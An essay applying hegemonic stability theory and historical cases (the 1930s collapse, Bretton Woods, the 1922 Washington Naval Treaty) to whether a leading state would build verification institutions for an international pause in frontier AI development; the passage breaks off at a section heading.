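# Hegemonic stability theory and an AI pause: would the leading power build the institutions?

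## When a dominant state builds international institutions

Hegemonic stability theory is the view in international relations that states are most likely to build and maintain common rules and institutions when one state is far stronger than the others and gains enough from the result to pay for it. Economists and political scientists developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why the world economy was open and orderly in some periods and not in others. The same reasoning is relevant to the pause in frontier AI that some researchers and politicians have called for, meaning an agreed, temporary halt to the development of models more capable than the best that now exist. No government would want to stop while a rival carried on in secret and gained a decisive advantage. Each would therefore want verification, a way to check that the others are complying, for example by inspecting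 the data centers where companies train their models. The question is whether the leading power in AI would design, pay for and run such a system, and what would persuade a weaker rival to rely on it.

In this literature, a hegemon is a state with far more of the relevant resources than any other. The word comes from the Greek for political leadership (Gilpin 1987, *The Political Economy of International Relations*). The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the theory its name in 1980, although he was one of its critics. Charles Kindleberger, the economic historian who first set it out, preferred "leadership" or "responsibility". The choice of word reflects a disagreement over whether a dominant state that builds institutions is serving everyone or looking after itself.

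### Public goods and free riders

Both camps start from the economics of public goods. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Gilpin's example is a sidewalk. People can walk on it whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding, and it usually leaves a group with less of the good than its members would all have been willing to pay for. Inside a country, a government can solve the problem by taxing everyone. No authority can tax states, so an international public good tends to appear only when some state finds it worthwhile to pay a disproportionate share of the cost.

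Gilpin's examples of collective goods include an open trading system, in which a tariff cut granted to one country extends to all, and a stable international currency. He also includes international security, though he warns that this example is more debatable. An AI pause would fall under security. If frontier AI carries a risk of catastrophe, reducing that risk benefits every country, including those that don't help pay for inspections.

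Institutions have the same difficulty. Scholars call the rules, procedures and bodies that states use to handle one issue a "regime", and setting one up takes effort. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, observed that coordination among states itself has many features of a public good, so governments produce too little of it even when all of them would gain.

### Kindleberger: leadership as a service

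Kindleberger made his argument in *The World in Depression*, a history of the slump of the 1930s that he published in 1973. He blamed the depth of the slump on "British inability and United States unwillingness" to stabilize the world economy, in a passage that the blog *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) reproduces. He had three tasks in mind:

- keeping a relatively open market for distress goods, the goods that producers must sell at almost any price because demand elsewhere has collapsed;
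- lending abroad for the long term in a counter-cyclical way, which means lending more when the world economy weakens;
- discounting in a crisis, which means supplying cash against sound assets that nobody else will accept during a panic.

By 1981 he had added two more. Gilpin quotes him as saying that a leader in a world of floating exchange rates and integrated capital markets must also, to some degree, manage exchange rates and coordinate national monetary policies.

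All of this costs the leader most in a slump, when its own producers want protection from cheap imports and its own banks want their money at home. Kindleberger's leader keeps its market open and continues to lend anyway, and in Gilpin's reading it does so largely out of concern for the world economy as a whole.

*Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) summarizes the reasoning for why one country has to supply international stability. In a world of small and medium-sized countries, each is tempted to pursue its own interests and hope that others will supply the stability. Only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to supply it on its own. In Kindleberger's words, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Cohen, 2008, *International Political Economy*).

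Kindleberger put more weight on crises than on routine upkeep. In his account, Britain's willingness to act as lender of last resort softened five financial panics between 1825 and 1907. An AI pause would also be hardest to maintain in a crisis. Inspectors might count chips for years without trouble before somebody found a large amount of computing that no one could explain. The parties would need to know beforehand who would investigate and who would respond to a breakout, a secret resumption of the restricted work to win a decisive lead. They would also need to act before the side that had kept its word lost its position.

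He accepted that a dominant country can use its power to tilt results in its favor. He also thought that several countries might lead together, which would spread the burden and reduce the danger that others would see leadership as "a cloak for domination and exploitation". Gilpin, who quotes the passage, considered joint leadership possible but unlikely.

### Gilpin: leadership as self-interest

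Gilpin also held that dominant states provide public goods, but he gave a different motive. In an argument he first made in 1981 and revised in 1987, he said that dominant states write the rules because they benefit from them. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 promoted free trade, supplied the main international currency and policed the system because the benefits to them exceeded the costs. Other countries went along partly because they gained as well. In his view, the United States acted from "enlightened self-interest" and for its own security.

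According to Gilpin, this hegemon's tasks also include preventing cheating and free riding, enforcing the rules and getting other countries to share the costs. The size of its economy gives it the means to do this. It can open its market to friendly states, close it to unfriendly ones, and grant or refuse access to capital and technology. Gilpin took from the economist Albert Hirschman the idea that economic power is fundamentally the capacity to interrupt commerce, though he thought that people greatly exaggerate what sanctions achieve.

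In Gilpin's account, even a hegemon at its height can persuade other major powers to keep liberal trade rules but cannot force them. A liberal order therefore also needs a hegemon with liberal aims and shared interests among the major powers. He thought that the arrangement weakens when other states come to see the hegemon as self-serving, when its own citizens believe that foreigners are cheating, or when the burdens of leadership outweigh its benefits. These conditions matter for an AI pause because no pause would work without the consent of the trailing power, meaning the leader's strongest rival, and a hegemon cannot simply compel a state that powerful.

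The hegemon then loses the means to lead, partly through its own success. Military costs and consumption at home rise faster than savings and productive investment. Open trade carries its technology and methods to other countries, which combine them with cheaper labor and newer factories. These competitors reduce the surplus that paid for leadership, and the hegemon's public grows tired of free riders. A declining hegemon may start to exploit its position while it still can. Gilpin believed the United States had begun to shift from a "benevolent" to a "predatory" hegemon by the 1980s. The time before decline varies greatly. He credited Venice with a millennium of economic dominance in the western Mediterranean, Britain with more than a century, and the United States with about three decades before it began to decline.

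Gilpin acknowledged that two hegemonic systems are too few to prove or disprove hegemonic stability theory. He also applied it only to liberal economic orders, and considered a hegemon necessary but not sufficient for their full development. Applying the theory to an AI pause extends its logic to a field in which the dominant state must limit a source of its own power, which Britain seldom had to do for free trade.

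### When one state gains enough to pay alone

Both versions rest on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. His *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a "privileged group" as one in which at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it even if that member has to pay the entire cost. The member's decision depends on its own gain, however much everybody else would gain.

Suppose a lighthouse costs 6 to build and is worth 30 in total to the shipowners in a port. An owner with two fifths of the ships gains 12 from it and builds it, and the others get the remaining 18 for nothing. If ten owners have equal shares instead, each would gain only 3, so none of them builds it, although it is still worth five times its cost. Olson called the first case the exploitation of the great by the small, and Gilpin accepted that hegemons tend to overpay for the same reason. Keohane similarly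 wrote that a government will organize a regime only if the benefits it expects for itself, with later benefits counting for less, exceed its costs of organizing the regime.

A pause asks the leader for something besides money, because the leader must also stop its own progress. A simple inequality extends Olson's test to cover this. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers only show how the parts fit together. The leader builds the institution alone when

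sB ≥ C + L

where B is the total benefit of the institution and the pause that it supports, s is the leader's share of that benefit, C is the cost of the institution, and L is what the leader loses by halting its own progress. Take B = 30, s = 0.4 and C = 6, as in the port.

| Situation | Leader's gain, sB | Cost plus loss, C + L | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gives up no progress of its own (L = 0) | 12 | 6 | Yes |
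| The leader halts and expects its rival to carry on (L = 9) | 12 | 15 | No |
| The rival makes a matching halt (L = 4) | 12 | 10 | Yes |

With these figures the leader can bear a loss of up to 6. It would also build at L = 9 if it captured half of the total benefit. The rival's behavior matters more than the leader's share. If both stop, the leader keeps its lead and gives up only what further progress would have earned, whereas if it stops alone, its lead shrinks. But the leader can't reliably tell whether the rival has stopped until the verification system works, so it has to commit to the institution before it can be sure that L is 4 and not 9.

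The trailing power makes a similar calculation. Suppose its share of the benefit is 0.3, worth 9, and it loses 10 by being frozen in second place. It will refuse, even if the leader pays for all the inspectors. In the last row of the table, however, the leader has a surplus of 2. It could offer a side payment worth a little more than 1, in money, technology or some other concession, and both would gain. Olson's big shipowner didn't need to make such a payment, because the lighthouse worked whether or not the small owners approved.

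### Could a small group do without the hegemon?

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that writers on the subject had conflated two theories. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* describes the benevolent version as one in which a state with far more resources than others provides public goods to everybody else. In the coercive version, the dominant state makes others contribute, much as a government levies a tax. The weaker states then gain only if what they receive is worth more than what the leader takes, and calling the arrangement a service hides whether they do. Snidal also complained that the theory is easily used to defend hegemony as good for everyone. Gilpin replied that its proponents knew well that hegemons exploit their position, and that Kindleberger had been among the harshest critics of American economic policy. This reply defends the proponents,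 but it does little to help a weaker state judge whether a particular offer is generous.

Snidal also saw no reason to assume, as both versions do, that states cannot supply a public good together. In the lighthouse example, if the largest owner's share falls from 0.4 to 0.15, that owner gains only 4.5 from a lighthouse that costs 6, so it will not build alone. But if two owners of that size split the cost, each pays 3 and gains 4.5. Neither can profitably leave the other to pay the full cost, because the other would not build alone either. The group therefore still gets its lighthouse without a hegemon.

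Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but considered his argument ill-founded and offered a different model to support the claim. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, modeled joint leadership as a game in which several states can supply the good together. Gilpin conceded that the major economies were few enough to cooperate without a hegemon, but added that trade and monetary cooperation had in practice become harder as power spread to Japan and the developing countries.

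Frontier AI fits Snidal's argument that a small group of states can cooperate without a hegemon. The United States and China matter far more than any other country, and two parties can monitor each other more easily than a hundred can. But a small group still has to agree on how to share the burden, and its members must want the same thing badly enough. The two powers may not cooperate if each hopes to win outright.

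### Why states want regimes, and why regimes last

Keohane argued that hegemonic stability theory deals only with the supply of international regimes. It holds that, at any given level of demand, more concentrated power produces more regimes, but it doesn't explain why governments want them in the first place. As a result, it explains poorly why regimes change more slowly than the distribution of power, why some last much longer than others in the same field, and why there were far more of them in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when British leadership was supposedly at its height.

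To explain the demand for regimes, Keohane inverted a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had shown that independent parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome without a central authority if the law settles who is liable for what, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. Under those conditions, governments could make each agreement as the need arose. World politics meets none of them, so a regime is worth having if it partly supplies what is missing. In Keohane's view, regimes do little to create enforceable law but are much more effective at giving states a standing framework for negotiation and better information about one another.

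Several of the information problems that Keohane describes would complicate an AI pause. If one side knows more than the other, the less informed side may refuse a bargain that would have benefited both. He compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one may not buy at all. A state may also sign in bad faith or promise what it cannot deliver. Keohane expected secretive governments to have more trouble with these problems than open ones, because potential partners find it harder to judge what a secretive government will do.

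He also separated regimes that control their members' behavior from regimes that share risk, as an insurance pool does. Pooling makes sense when losses fall on some members and spare others, but it offers little against a disaster that hits everyone at once and equally hard. The gravest risks that people attribute to frontier AI are of this latter kind, so the remaining option is a control regime, which is more demanding.

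Demand also helps explain why regimes can survive a hegemon's decline. Once a regime gives officials a reliable channel to one another, their demand for it can for a time outweigh the growing difficulty of running it without a hegemon. Keohane borrowed a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which cooperation settles at either a high or a low level and only a large change in conditions moves it from one to the other. The model fitted the postwar economic regimes, which did not collapse at once when American dominance eroded in the 1970s. The same inertia would make a pause harder to establish, because rival powers with no habit of jointly restraining AI start at the low level, and in this model reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there.

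Keohane, a critic of hegemonic stability theory, accepted more of its account of how regimes are created than its reputation as a refuted idea suggests. He wrote that regimes with enforcement need the backing of states with coercive resources, and he called the evidence on whether hegemony is necessary or merely helpful inconclusive. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he allowed that hegemony "often plays an important role, even a crucial one" in the creation of regimes, but doubted that future cooperation would depend on it. Gilpin granted that regimes are easier to maintain than to establish, and quoted Kindleberger's remark that the World Health Organization took eighty years to create and get working despite the obvious benefits of controlling disease. Keohane and Gilpin disagree mostly about what happens after a hegemon declines. An AI pause has no existing regime to inherit and would need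 a new one, and even Keohane thought a dominant state can matter a good deal in creating regimes.

### Are the goods public at all?

The political scientist John Conybeare questioned whether open trade is a public good. Members of a trading system can shut others out, there are few major beneficiaries, and states can punish cheats by withdrawing concessions. He thought trade was better modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains from cooperating but gains more by cheating while the other cooperates. He added that a hegemon interested in its own income would not choose free trade, because it would gain more from a tariff set high enough to move world prices in its favor.

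Gilpin admitted that these criticisms "have merit" and weaken the argument. He replied that pure public goods hardly exist. Even a sidewalk serves only people whom the country has let in, and a trade war would hurt states outside the trading system as well as those inside it. A hegemon that cares about its alliances and fears retaliation also has reasons not to impose the tariff. He thought the prisoner's dilemma described the system increasingly well as a hegemon declined.

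Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), answered critics of the theory's assumptions about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. She argued that a far-sighted hegemon can have good reasons to forgo the optimal tariff, that the power to exclude cheats does not remove the temptation to cheat, and that a small group still has to detect and punish cheating. In her view the theory survived these criticisms, but its proponents had neglected the more basic problem that states trade in an anarchic world, where a trading partner may be a rival that can turn its gains into military strength.

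Her last point applies more strongly to AI than to textiles or wheat, because the activity a pause restricts is itself a source of military and economic power. Conybeare's distinction is also useful, since a pause would involve both kinds of goods. Nobody could exclude a country from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe, but a leader could easily deny it inspection data, advanced chips or the results of safety research. The leader could offer these in return for joining, though recipients would have reason to worry that it might later cut them off.

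### What one state can supply and what any state can spoil

Public goods also differ in how contributions add up, and this starts to weaken the comparison between a leading power in trade and one in AI. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the difference in 1983 with a low, round island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so a single careless resident floods everybody, however high the neighbors build. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. He contrasted it with "best-shot" goods, such as defense against a single missile by a ring of batteries, where one hit is enough.

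Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied the idea to world politics in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One capable state could deflect an asteroid for the whole planet, but smallpox endangered every country until the last country with cases eliminated it. Barrett treated mutual restraint as a separate kind of good, which states provide by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

A pause needs goods from both ends of this range. A monitoring network of satellites, sensors and analysts is close to the asteroid case, because one rich state can pay for much of it and the data are as useful as if fifty states had shared the bill. Restraint is close to the sea wall. If one party with enough compute (the chips and data centers that run AI) keeps training more capable models, the others' halt loses most of its value.

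The table above does not show this difference, because it keeps B at 30 whatever the rival does. Suppose a halt by the leader alone is worth only 5 to the world. The leader's share is then 2, while its cost and loss total 15. Even the entire benefit would be less than 15, so no increase in the leader's share would make the halt worthwhile. Doubling its spending on inspectors would not produce the good either.

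Two powers in a race are in some ways worse off than Hirshleifer's islanders. No islander gains from having a low wall while the neighbors' walls are high, so each will build if confident that the rest will. But a state that trains in secret while its rival pauses may win a lasting lead. Drawing on the political scientist Arthur Stein, Keohane argued that when each side has such a temptation, cooperation requires assurance that the other side will also pass up its best selfish move, and a regime that defines cheating in advance. In another respect, the pure weakest-link model is too pessimistic, because a country with few advanced chips cannot break a pause on its own. Only a handful of countries therefore need to comply, and a halt that a minor developer evades could still slow the field.

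Olson's test therefore works much better for the network than for restraint. Knowing whether the leader's gain exceeds its cost is nearly enough for the network, but restraint requires the leader to change what another government finds worthwhile. It can do this by offering side payments, making threats, or making cheating easier to detect. Threats are a particular problem because, as Gilpin observed, a hegemon cannot compel other powerful states.

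Monitoring helps with restraint only if the trailing power believes what it is shown, which is harder when the leader does all the monitoring. Keohane argues that a less informed party hesitates to deal with a better informed one, as a used-car buyer does with a seller. A rival that received only what American or Chinese analysts chose to pass on would be in much the same position. It would need to monitor the leader's data centers as well as have its own monitored, and to have some way of checking the instruments.

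## The 1930s collapse and the order built after 1945

Kindleberger based the theory on a contrast between two periods. No country took responsibility for the world economy after the First World War, and it collapsed after 1929. The United States took responsibility after the Second World War, and trade and output recovered. According to the theory, American leadership explains the different outcomes.

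### From the 1929 crash to the London conference

The collapse began with American credit, according to Kindleberger (1988) in *The 1930s and the 1980s*. A stock market boom that started in New York in 1928 pushed up interest rates, and American lending to Germany, Australia, Argentina and other borrowers dried up. When the market crashed in October 1929, the New York banks were busy sorting out their loans to stockbrokers and cut off credit to commodity dealers. Exporters then shipped coffee, copper, rubber and similar goods to New York before finding buyers. Because the dealers could no longer borrow to buy these goods, prices fell by 10 to 25 percent, which badly hurt the exporting countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York cut its lending rate from 6 percent to 2 percent by Christmas 1930, but this did not restore confidence.

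Countries with unsold goods needed a market for them, but in June 1930 President Hoover signed the Smoot–Hawley tariff, which raised American import duties, over the protests of 1,028 economists. More than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger called the tariff a disaster at a time when prices were already falling, though he did not think it had set off the Depression. Britain kept its market fairly open for longer, but it raised tariffs in 1931 and gave up free trade altogether at the Ottawa conference of 1932 (Krasner 1976, *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*).

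The banking crisis of 1931 started in Vienna in May and soon reached Berlin and London. According to Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, it spread because German banks had deposits in Vienna, London merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, and investors began to fear that banks in other countries had the same hidden problems. A large lender could have supplied cash until the panic passed, but Kindleberger found nobody in that role. The Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria but was too small and too new. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the money, but in Kindleberger's view they had not yet recognized their international responsibilities.

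In September 1931 Britain left the gold standard, the system under which governments exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed price. About two dozen countries then devalued their currencies. Belgium's central bank, which had lost a quarter of the value of its sterling reserves, began selling its dollars in case the dollar was devalued too.

The last chance for a joint response was the World Economic Conference in London in June 1933. Poland, Belgium, Japan and Britain had proposals for recovery, but Kindleberger wrote that these "fell on deaf United States ears" because they required the United States to spend its money. President Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold before the conference. According to Krasner, this changed the meeting's basic assumptions and undercut the effort to rebuild the Western economy.

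Britain could no longer afford two of Kindleberger's three tasks, long-term lending and lending in a crisis, on the scale required. The United States could afford all three but performed them only occasionally. Hoover proposed a moratorium on war debts and reparations in June 1931, for example, but a year later the United States refused to attend the conference that in effect ended reparations.

A willing lender might still have failed. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, notes that Britain raised $650 million in New York and Paris with little delay. Emergency lending to all the countries under pressure came to about $1 billion, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt, and it came from a group of creditors. Larger loans might have saved the pound if investors had merely panicked, but would only have postponed the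 collapse if they had good reason to doubt it. Historians disagree about which was true. Either way, Eichengreen thought the loans would have had to be extremely large, even by the standards of the periods when Britain or the United States was dominant.

### What the United States supplied after 1944

At the end of the Second World War, the United States held about 60 percent of the world's gold. In 1950 it produced a third of the world's goods and services, according to Cohen. In July 1944, it had hosted the conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, that designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF would lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency and oversee exchange rates, and the World Bank would finance reconstruction and development.

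Britain and the United States had brought rival plans for the Fund. The British plan, by the economist John Maynard Keynes, would have let countries in deficit borrow largely at their own discretion, with the United States as the main creditor. The American plan, by the Treasury official Harry Dexter White, left the decision to lend with the Fund and capped what the United States could owe. Eichengreen gives the sums:

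| | Total resources | Most the United States could have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes's plan | $26 billion | $23 billion |
| White's plan | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Final agreement | $8.8 billion | $2.75 billion |

The United States provided 31 percent of total contributions to the International Monetary Fund. Votes in the Fund depended mainly on these contributions, called quotas, so the United States also had by far the largest vote.

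The final figures are much closer to White's plan, but Britain won more on the rules than its position would suggest. The United States at first wanted the Fund to be able to veto any change in a country's exchange rate, and later proposed requiring approval from 80 percent of members. The final text let a country devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which it did not define. Britain also secured the right to keep capital controls, which protected it from a run on the large sterling balances that foreigners had built up during the war. Eichengreen attributes these concessions partly to able British negotiators and partly to timing. The United States also needed an agreement and wanted it before the war ended. Few other major economies could take part then, and the United States could not play them off against one another.

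Europe needed American machinery to rebuild but had few dollars to buy it with, and the Fund was too small to cover this immediate shortage. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave sixteen countries $11.6 billion in grants between mid-1948 and mid-1952. It also tolerated discrimination against its exports and a round of European devaluations in 1949 that made European goods cheaper. In Kindleberger's terms, the United States was now lending when others were weak and keeping its market open.

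The United States got a lot in return. American officials used the country's economic leverage to make Britain end imperial preference, which had favored trade within the British Empire over American exports. Some historians argue that they also used Marshall aid to get European concessions on trade with Germany and on the IMF's oversight of exchange rates. The dollar became the main reserve currency, and because other governments wanted to hold dollars, the United States could consume more than it produced for years. The French complained that this helped the United States pay for the Vietnam War and buy up foreign companies.

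Eichengreen's paper uses a model to suggest why a dominant state might prefer paying others to punishing them. Two countries share a monetary system, and either can devalue to take output from the other. Each devaluation also damages the system, and the countries bear that damage in proportion to their size. Suppose a devaluation shifts 6 units of output and does 10 units of damage.

- If the countries are equal, each bears 5 of the damage, so a country that devalues alone comes out 1 ahead. But the other then loses 11, and can reduce its loss to 10 by devaluing as well. Both end up 10 worse off, so neither has reason to start.
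- If one country is four times the size of the other, the small one bears only 2 of the damage and gains 4 by devaluing. The large one loses 14, but retaliating would increase its loss to 16. It does better to pay the small country something between 4 and 14 to stay in line.

In the model, a dominant state can readily make side payments but is poor at enforcing agreements. Countries of similar size can deter each other by threatening to retaliate. Eichengreen adds that the prospect of side payments weakens this deterrent, because a country may threaten to leave in order to be bought off. In an AI pause between two near-equals, retaliation would mean resuming development. That threat is useful only if the compliant side can detect a breach while it still has time to catch up.

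### How well dominance fits the record

Krasner was the first to test systematically whether dominance and open trade are linked. He measured openness by tariffs, by trade as a share of national income, and by how far trade stayed within regional blocs. He measured a state's power by its income per person, the size of its economy, and its shares of world trade and investment. He predicted that trade would open while a dominant state was rising and close as it declined.

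| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Closed | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, far ahead | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, in relative decline | Opened further | Not fully |

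The theory fits only three of the six periods, which is a weak result, and one of the failures is the period between the wars, on which Kindleberger built his case. Kindleberger can explain that period because he treats willingness to lead as separate from power. But this makes the theory less useful for prediction, since an observer in 1925 could have measured American power without knowing how the United States would use it.

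Krasner explained the cases that did not fit the theory by arguing that governments keep old policies until a crisis makes them impossible, partly because those policies have strengthened the groups that benefit from them. The United States had protected its industries for a century. Congressional committees set tariffs, gave almost any industry a hearing, and settled conflicts by raising protection for everyone. Congress gave the president more control over tariffs only after the Depression began. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 led to treaties with 27 countries before 1945, but tariffs had been so high that the cuts had a limited effect.

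The United States may also have been less able to lead in the 1920s than Kindleberger's account implies. It had overtaken Britain on all four of Krasner's measures of power, but its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than the next country's. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's share had been about twice its nearest rival's. Krasner left open whether the United States could have created an open system then, but he was sure that it hardly tried.

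The United States became the strongest economy at the end of the First World War but accepted the role of leader only about 25 years later, after a depression and another world war. A leading power in AI could likewise be able to pay for a verification system long before it wanted one, and companies that had grown rich on unrestricted development would have the motive and the means to prolong the delay. Catastrophe changed American policy, but a pause is meant to prevent catastrophe, so its supporters cannot count on one to persuade the leader.

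Eichengreen asked how far the gold standard before 1914 and the Bretton Woods system depended on one dominant state. Britain had less to do with the spread of the gold standard than the theory suggests. Most countries adopted it after 1870 because new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation in countries that still used silver. Once the system was running, other central banks followed the Bank of England's lead, but largely because they already agreed that defending their currencies came first. When London raised interest rates and drew in gold, the other European financial centers raised theirs too and passed much of the strain on to poorer countries outside Europe.

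Britain was not always the lender in a crisis, either. Eichengreen cites Kindleberger's own observation that in 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England would have been borrowing rather than lending, and he identifies Paris as the lender. The Bretton Woods system also needed help in the 1960s, when the Group of Ten leading financial powers organized the rescues of currencies in trouble. When speculators bet against the dollar's gold price in 1967 and 1968, a pool of countries sold $3 billion of gold to defend it, including $2.2 billion from the United States.

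Eichengreen concluded that a dominant state had helped at certain moments, especially just after 1945, but that the system had always depended on cooperation too. He also thought that such leadership weakens itself over time. The world economy needed a growing supply of dollars, but the stock of American gold backing them did not grow. By 1965 foreign governments held more claims on that gold than the United States could meet, and in 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

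With so few cases, it is easier to cast doubt on a simple claim than to establish one. These cases make it hard to maintain that a very strong economy is enough to produce open trade, or that trade must close when the leader declines. They can't show how much of the postwar recovery was due to American leadership, because too much else had changed. Kindleberger wrote that policy improved after 1945 because economists knew more, because the United States led, or both. The postwar case is also a poor independent test of his theory because it helped inspire the theory. As a State Department official in 1947, he helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, and Cohen describes the theory as "simply the Marshall Plan writ large".

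### Why weaker states accepted American leadership

The political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) addresses the weaker states' side of the bargain in *After Victory*. He argues that a state that wins a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or turn its advantage into an order that they accept. The third option benefits the winner for longest, but the other states will fear that it really intends to dominate or abandon them. The winner can calm this fear by joining institutions whose rules also bind it. These institutions give weaker states a regular say and make the winner's behavior easier to predict. In exchange, the weaker states commit themselves to the order while the leader is at its strongest. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner cannot make a temporary advantage permanent.

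Weaker states could wait for the leader to decline and then negotiate better terms. Ikenberry expects them to sign an agreement anyway when the gap in power is very large, because that is when they run the greatest risk of being dominated or abandoned while they wait. He also expects democracies to bind themselves more credibly than other states. Both conditions held between the United States and its partners after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States set up the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan, a far more extensive set than Britain had created in the nineteenth century. The rules that Britain won at Bretton Woods are an example of what a weaker partner could gain from such a bargain.

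It is less clear how tightly these institutions constrained the United States. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. Ikenberry acknowledged that the United States had tried to commit others while leaving itself as free as possible. The events of 1971 support Schweller, because the United States dropped its central monetary promise, to exchange dollars for gold, when keeping it became too expensive. But the alliances and most of the institutions outlived both that decision and the Cold War, which supports Ikenberry. Ikenberry (2019) later reconsidered the argument in light of China's rise and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

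A trailing power in AI would have more to lose if the leader abandoned a pause than America's partners did in 1971. Those partners could let their currencies float, but a country that had halted its AI development might find the leader already too far ahead to catch. It would therefore want early warning from inspectors as well as a seat on a governing board.

The largest gap in the postwar evidence is the Soviet Union, which joined neither the IMF nor the Marshall Plan and kept its trade within its own bloc. The United States won the consent of countries that already depended on it. Krasner describes American military protection as an overwhelming incentive for the other industrial economies to accept an open system. He adds that the United States tolerated Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market to keep both regions in its sphere of influence. American generosity was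 therefore partly motivated by rivalry with the Soviet Union, whereas an AI pause would have to include the leading power's main rival.

Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO at the end of the Cold War partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. If he is right, self-binding can reassure an adversary as well as an ally. But by then the Soviet Union was looking for a way out of the competition, and a trailing power that still hopes to win would be harder to reassure.

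The leader in AI would also have more reason to withhold help than the United States had after 1945. The countries that received Marshall aid were not competing with the United States for first place, so their recovery gave it stronger allies and better customers. An AI leader that offered its rival advanced chips or technology in return for joining a pause would strengthen the country most likely to overtake it if the pause broke down.

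## The battleship-building pause of 1922

The United States did little to steady the world economy between the wars, but in 1921 it persuaded its two main naval rivals to stop building battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, is an unusually close match for a pause offered by the state best placed to win a race. The halt lasted until the end of 1936, with a few agreed exceptions and no inspections.

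### Three building programs

The United States, Japan and Britain were racing to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armored battle cruisers. Congress had approved 16 in 1916. By the autumn of 1921 American shipyards had finished one, and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 percent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, a collection edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). Japan was working toward an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had ordered four very large ships, and its government had decided to keep pace with the other two countries if talks failed.

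The United States came out of the war as the strongest economy, and Britain owed it large debts. Even the British Admiralty's projections showed the United States staying ahead in an all-out contest, as Maurer reports in the same collection. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that his country was "simply not up to" competing with the Americans. Naval construction was taking as much as a third of Japan's national budget, as Robert Markle notes in his thesis *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985).

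But Congress was reluctant to pay for a race that the country could afford. Two leading senators told the American delegation that the navy's plans had no chance of being funded. Buckley adds that completing all three existing programs would have given the United States, Britain and Japan fleets in a ratio of about 10:11:9 by 1928. To do better, the United States would have had to order more ships. A treaty that held Japan to 6 on this scale would therefore leave the Americans in a stronger position than their own building program, for much less money. In the earlier inequality, the leader's loss from stopping, L, was small and may have been negative.

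Britain had already tried restraint without a treaty. After the war it cancelled three capital ships, hoping the Americans would follow, but they kept building. By late 1920 the British government felt it could not hold back much longer.

### Hughes's offer

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on November 12, 1921, by presenting a list of ships to scrap. Most delegates had expected a speech of welcome. The figures below come from the proposal printed with his speech in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

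| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage | Capital ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that existed only on paper. No country would start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, they could replace old ships up to a ceiling of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

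Most of this survived almost three months of bargaining. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set final ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The main exceptions to the building halt arose because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship that was nearly ready. To balance it, the United States completed two more of its unfinished ships and Britain built two new ones.

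The agreement needed no standing organization or budget. The parties would notify one another of new construction, and the United States would call a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. The leading power convened the talks and made the first sacrifice, which demanded much less of it than running an inspection service would have.

### Why Japan accepted

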